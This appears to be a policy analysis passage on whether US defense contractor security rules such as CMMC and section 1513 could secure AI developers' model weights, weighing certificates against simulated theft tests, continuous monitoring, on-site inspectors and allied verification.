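### The case for adapting the contractor rules

The DoD can refuse to buy from an AI developer that does not protect its model weights, without waiting for Congress to regulate the whole industry. It already writes security duties into contracts and passes them down to subcontractors, which for an AI developer would include its cloud provider.

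This power depends on how much the developer stands to lose. The DoD's 2025 contracts with four leading AI companies were worth up to $200 million each. That would transform a machine shop, but the largest developers earn billions of dollars a year from other customers. A developer can also stop working with the DoD. The DoD and Anthropic fell out in early 2026 over limits on military uses of Anthropic's Claude models, and the department left the company out of the May agreements. A developer with no DoD contract would have no duties under section 1513, even though its model weights would be just as useful to a thief.

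Incident reporting may be the most valuable part to copy. Clause 7012 requires a report within 72 hours only when an incident affects protected defense information or the systems that hold it. A developer could lose the weights of a commercial model without having to report it to the DoD under the clause. Extending the clause to cover such losses would be a modest change. The government would learn of thefts that companies prefer to keep quiet, and the duty to preserve traffic records for 90 days would let investigators estimate how much of a model had been taken. But the 72 hours begin only when the company discovers the incident, so the reporting duty is worth little without good monitoring.

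The False Claims Act would also have more force against an AI developer than against a valve maker. Because the act triples damages, a false security statement on a $200 million contract could in principle cost a company $600 million plus penalties, if a court treated the entire payment as the loss. A developer's employees are well placed to know whether such a statement is true. An executive who had to sign one every 90 days would probably ask more questions before signing.

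Finally, the United States already has more than 1,100 certified private assessors and DIBCAC's own inspectors, who know how to find shared passwords, unmonitored connections and forgotten accounts. Developers have such weaknesses too, and attackers will use any they find.

### The case against

The same assessors would lack the skills to check much of what matters at an AI developer. They learn to check 320 objectives that NIST wrote for ordinary office and factory networks. An AI developer's assessor has to be able to tell whether an interface for researchers leaks the model's weights, whether an accelerator runs only signed software, and whether a training cluster has undocumented network routes to the outside. The DoD could train specialists, but few people have these skills, and AI companies pay them well.

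Assessment boundaries are a worse problem, because a developer could offer the assessor a small network that serves only the DoD. The certificate would be accurate, but the copies of the weights on the public service and in the research cluster would remain unexamined. CMMC partly prevents this for drawings, because a contractor may put contract data only on systems with the required status. An equivalent rule for weights would bring every system that holds a copy inside the boundary. It is probably the most important change the DoD could make, and it would also be the most expensive for developers.

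A certificate based on a few days of assessment every three years suits AI developers even less than it suits machine shops. In three years, a shop may buy one server, while a large developer may open new data centers, change the software that runs its models and release several new models. If every significant change required a new assessment, as under CMMC, the developer would rarely have a current one.

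The baseline is also too low, since even CMMC Level 3 falls short of what RAND considers necessary against leading state hacking groups. Section 1513 requires a higher top tier, so this objection applies to the current CMMC and not to the framework Congress ordered. But if DoD is in a hurry, it could start with the existing 110 requirements and postpone the rest. Buyers might then take the certificate to mean that a foreign intelligence service could not steal the model weights, even though nobody had tested that.

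The stronger case is for keeping the contract duties but no longer treating the certificate as the main evidence. Reporting rules, legal liability and inspection powers all work without a private assessor's certificate. The assessor's checklist would still help catch basic mistakes.

### What could replace or supplement a certificate?

Defense ministries use certificates largely because they have too many suppliers to examine properly. That reason does not apply to leading AI developers. The May agreements involved eight companies, some of which mainly supply chips or cloud services. A government could examine each one far more closely than it could 100,000 contractors.

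**Simulated attacks.** With the developer's permission, an independent team tries to steal a file. Instead of using the real model weights, the developer could create a file of random numbers of the same size and store it in the same places under the same protections. The team would succeed if it got a tenth of the file out, the share RAND treats as the cautious minimum. The results would include how much of the file left the network before anyone noticed, and how long that took.

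A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that a system is secure. If ten independent attempts all fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as 26%, at a 95% confidence level. After thirty failures, it could still be almost 10%. Repeated attempts by the same team are not independent, and hired testers lack the years and money of an intelligence service. Letting testers start inside the network with an ordinary employee's account partly makes up for these limits, because they can check whether the inner defenses would hold if the outer ones failed, without taking months to get in.

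Instruments can continuously record how much data leaves each protected area, how many accounts can read the weights, and whether every machine runs approved software. If the developer of a one-terabyte model had adopted RAND's suggested limit of 50 gigabytes a year, the average would be at most about 137 megabytes a day. One gigabyte leaving in a day would stand out at once in these records, but an assessor who visits every three years would never see it.

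The main weakness is that the developer runs the instruments, and an intruder who controls the network might alter the readings. Sealed hardware that signs its own measurements would help. The readings also cover only known exits from the network. The US government is nonetheless moving toward continuous monitoring of its own systems. Section 1513 requires the DoD to evaluate commercial platforms for continuous monitoring, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would bring machine-readable data and real-time monitoring into the department's process for authorizing its systems. The certification every 90 days in the Banks and Gillibrand bill is a smaller step because it is still the company's own statement.

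Government assessors could work on site at AI developers, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors do at every operating American nuclear power plant. They could attend meetings, watch how staff handle exceptions, and inspect a new data center before the model weights arrive there. They could also hold security clearances and know from intelligence which methods foreign attackers currently use, information that private assessors usually lack. Placing five inspectors at each of ten developers would take 50 people.

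Those 50 inspectors would need rare skills, and some might come to identify with the company or hope for a job there. They would also become targets for thieves, since anyone who can inspect the systems may be able to help steal the model weights. Inspectors should therefore be able to read logs and settings without having access to the weights.

| Method | What it gives evidence of | What it can miss |
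|---|---|---|
| Certificate | The network met a list of requirements on the days of the assessment | Later changes, copies outside the boundary, attacks not on the list |
| Simulated attack | Whether a given team could get data out, and how soon staff noticed | Attackers with more time, money or inside help |
| Continuous measurement | How much data left through known exits, and who had access, at any time | Unknown exits, falsified readings |
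| Assessors on site | How people apply the rules, and what changes between tests | Weaknesses that only an attempted attack reveals |

The methods cover some of each other's gaps. A simulated attack can test whether the instruments work, for example by checking whether they record the attackers' traffic. An on-site inspector can confirm that the developer did not tighten its defenses just for the test. Combining the methods would cost far more than a CMMC assessment, but probably less than a large developer would lose if somebody copied its best model.

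### What could an ally conclude?

An ally has a stake in an American AI developer's security even if it buys nothing from the company, because someone who steals the developer's model can use it against targets in any country. By contrast, when a thief copies British drawings from a Sheffield machine shop, the loss falls mainly on Britain. An ally that isn't a customer also has no contract through which to demand better protection.

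If the DoD extended CMMC to model weights and a developer showed its status to the British government, British officials could conclude that, on certain dates, someone found that a particular network met the American requirements. They would need to know whether an outside assessor or the developer itself made that finding, since CMMC now relies on self-assessment. They would also need the assessment boundary and a list of every place the developer keeps the weights, because a CMMC status includes neither.

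Allies could not conclude that nobody had already stolen the weights. They also could not assume that Washington would tell them about a theft or a failed test, because a government has reasons to protect the reputation of its leading companies. The British government would have the same reasons if the developer were British.

The experience of defense contractors suggests that governments would not accept each other's certifications of AI developers. Section 1513 covers any company with a DoD agreement, wherever it is based. A French developer that sold a model to the DoD would presumably have to meet the American requirements even if it held a French certificate, just as foreign machine shops must. Governments do recognize each other's certificates for security products such as firewalls, but that precedent would not help. Although copies of a model are identical, as copies of a firewall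 are, a buyer worried about theft needs to know how secure the places that hold them are.

Allies recognize the older rules more readily because they already accept each other's clearances. If a government took control of a model and classified it, allies could share it under their existing security agreements, but they would still have to trust the owner's authorization of its own computers. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would also order a plan to remove unnecessary procedures from the American industrial security manual for AUKUS work. The bill's prospects are uncertain. The House passed its version of the defense policy law by 216 votes to 212 in July, a week after Democrats had blocked the Senate's (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, were still comparing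 the House's bill with a Senate committee's text.

An ally would learn most by taking part in the checks. Its specialists could join an American team in trying to steal the dummy file, or receive signed readings from the instruments that measure outgoing data. DIBCAC's joint assessments are a starting point, though they apply only the American standard. The two governments could run a simulated attack without first agreeing on a standard, because both could see how much of the file got out, but they would have to agree on who may enter the network. The developer's systems may hold DoD data as well as the weights, and Washington could object to British testers for the same reason London objects to American investigators in British firms.
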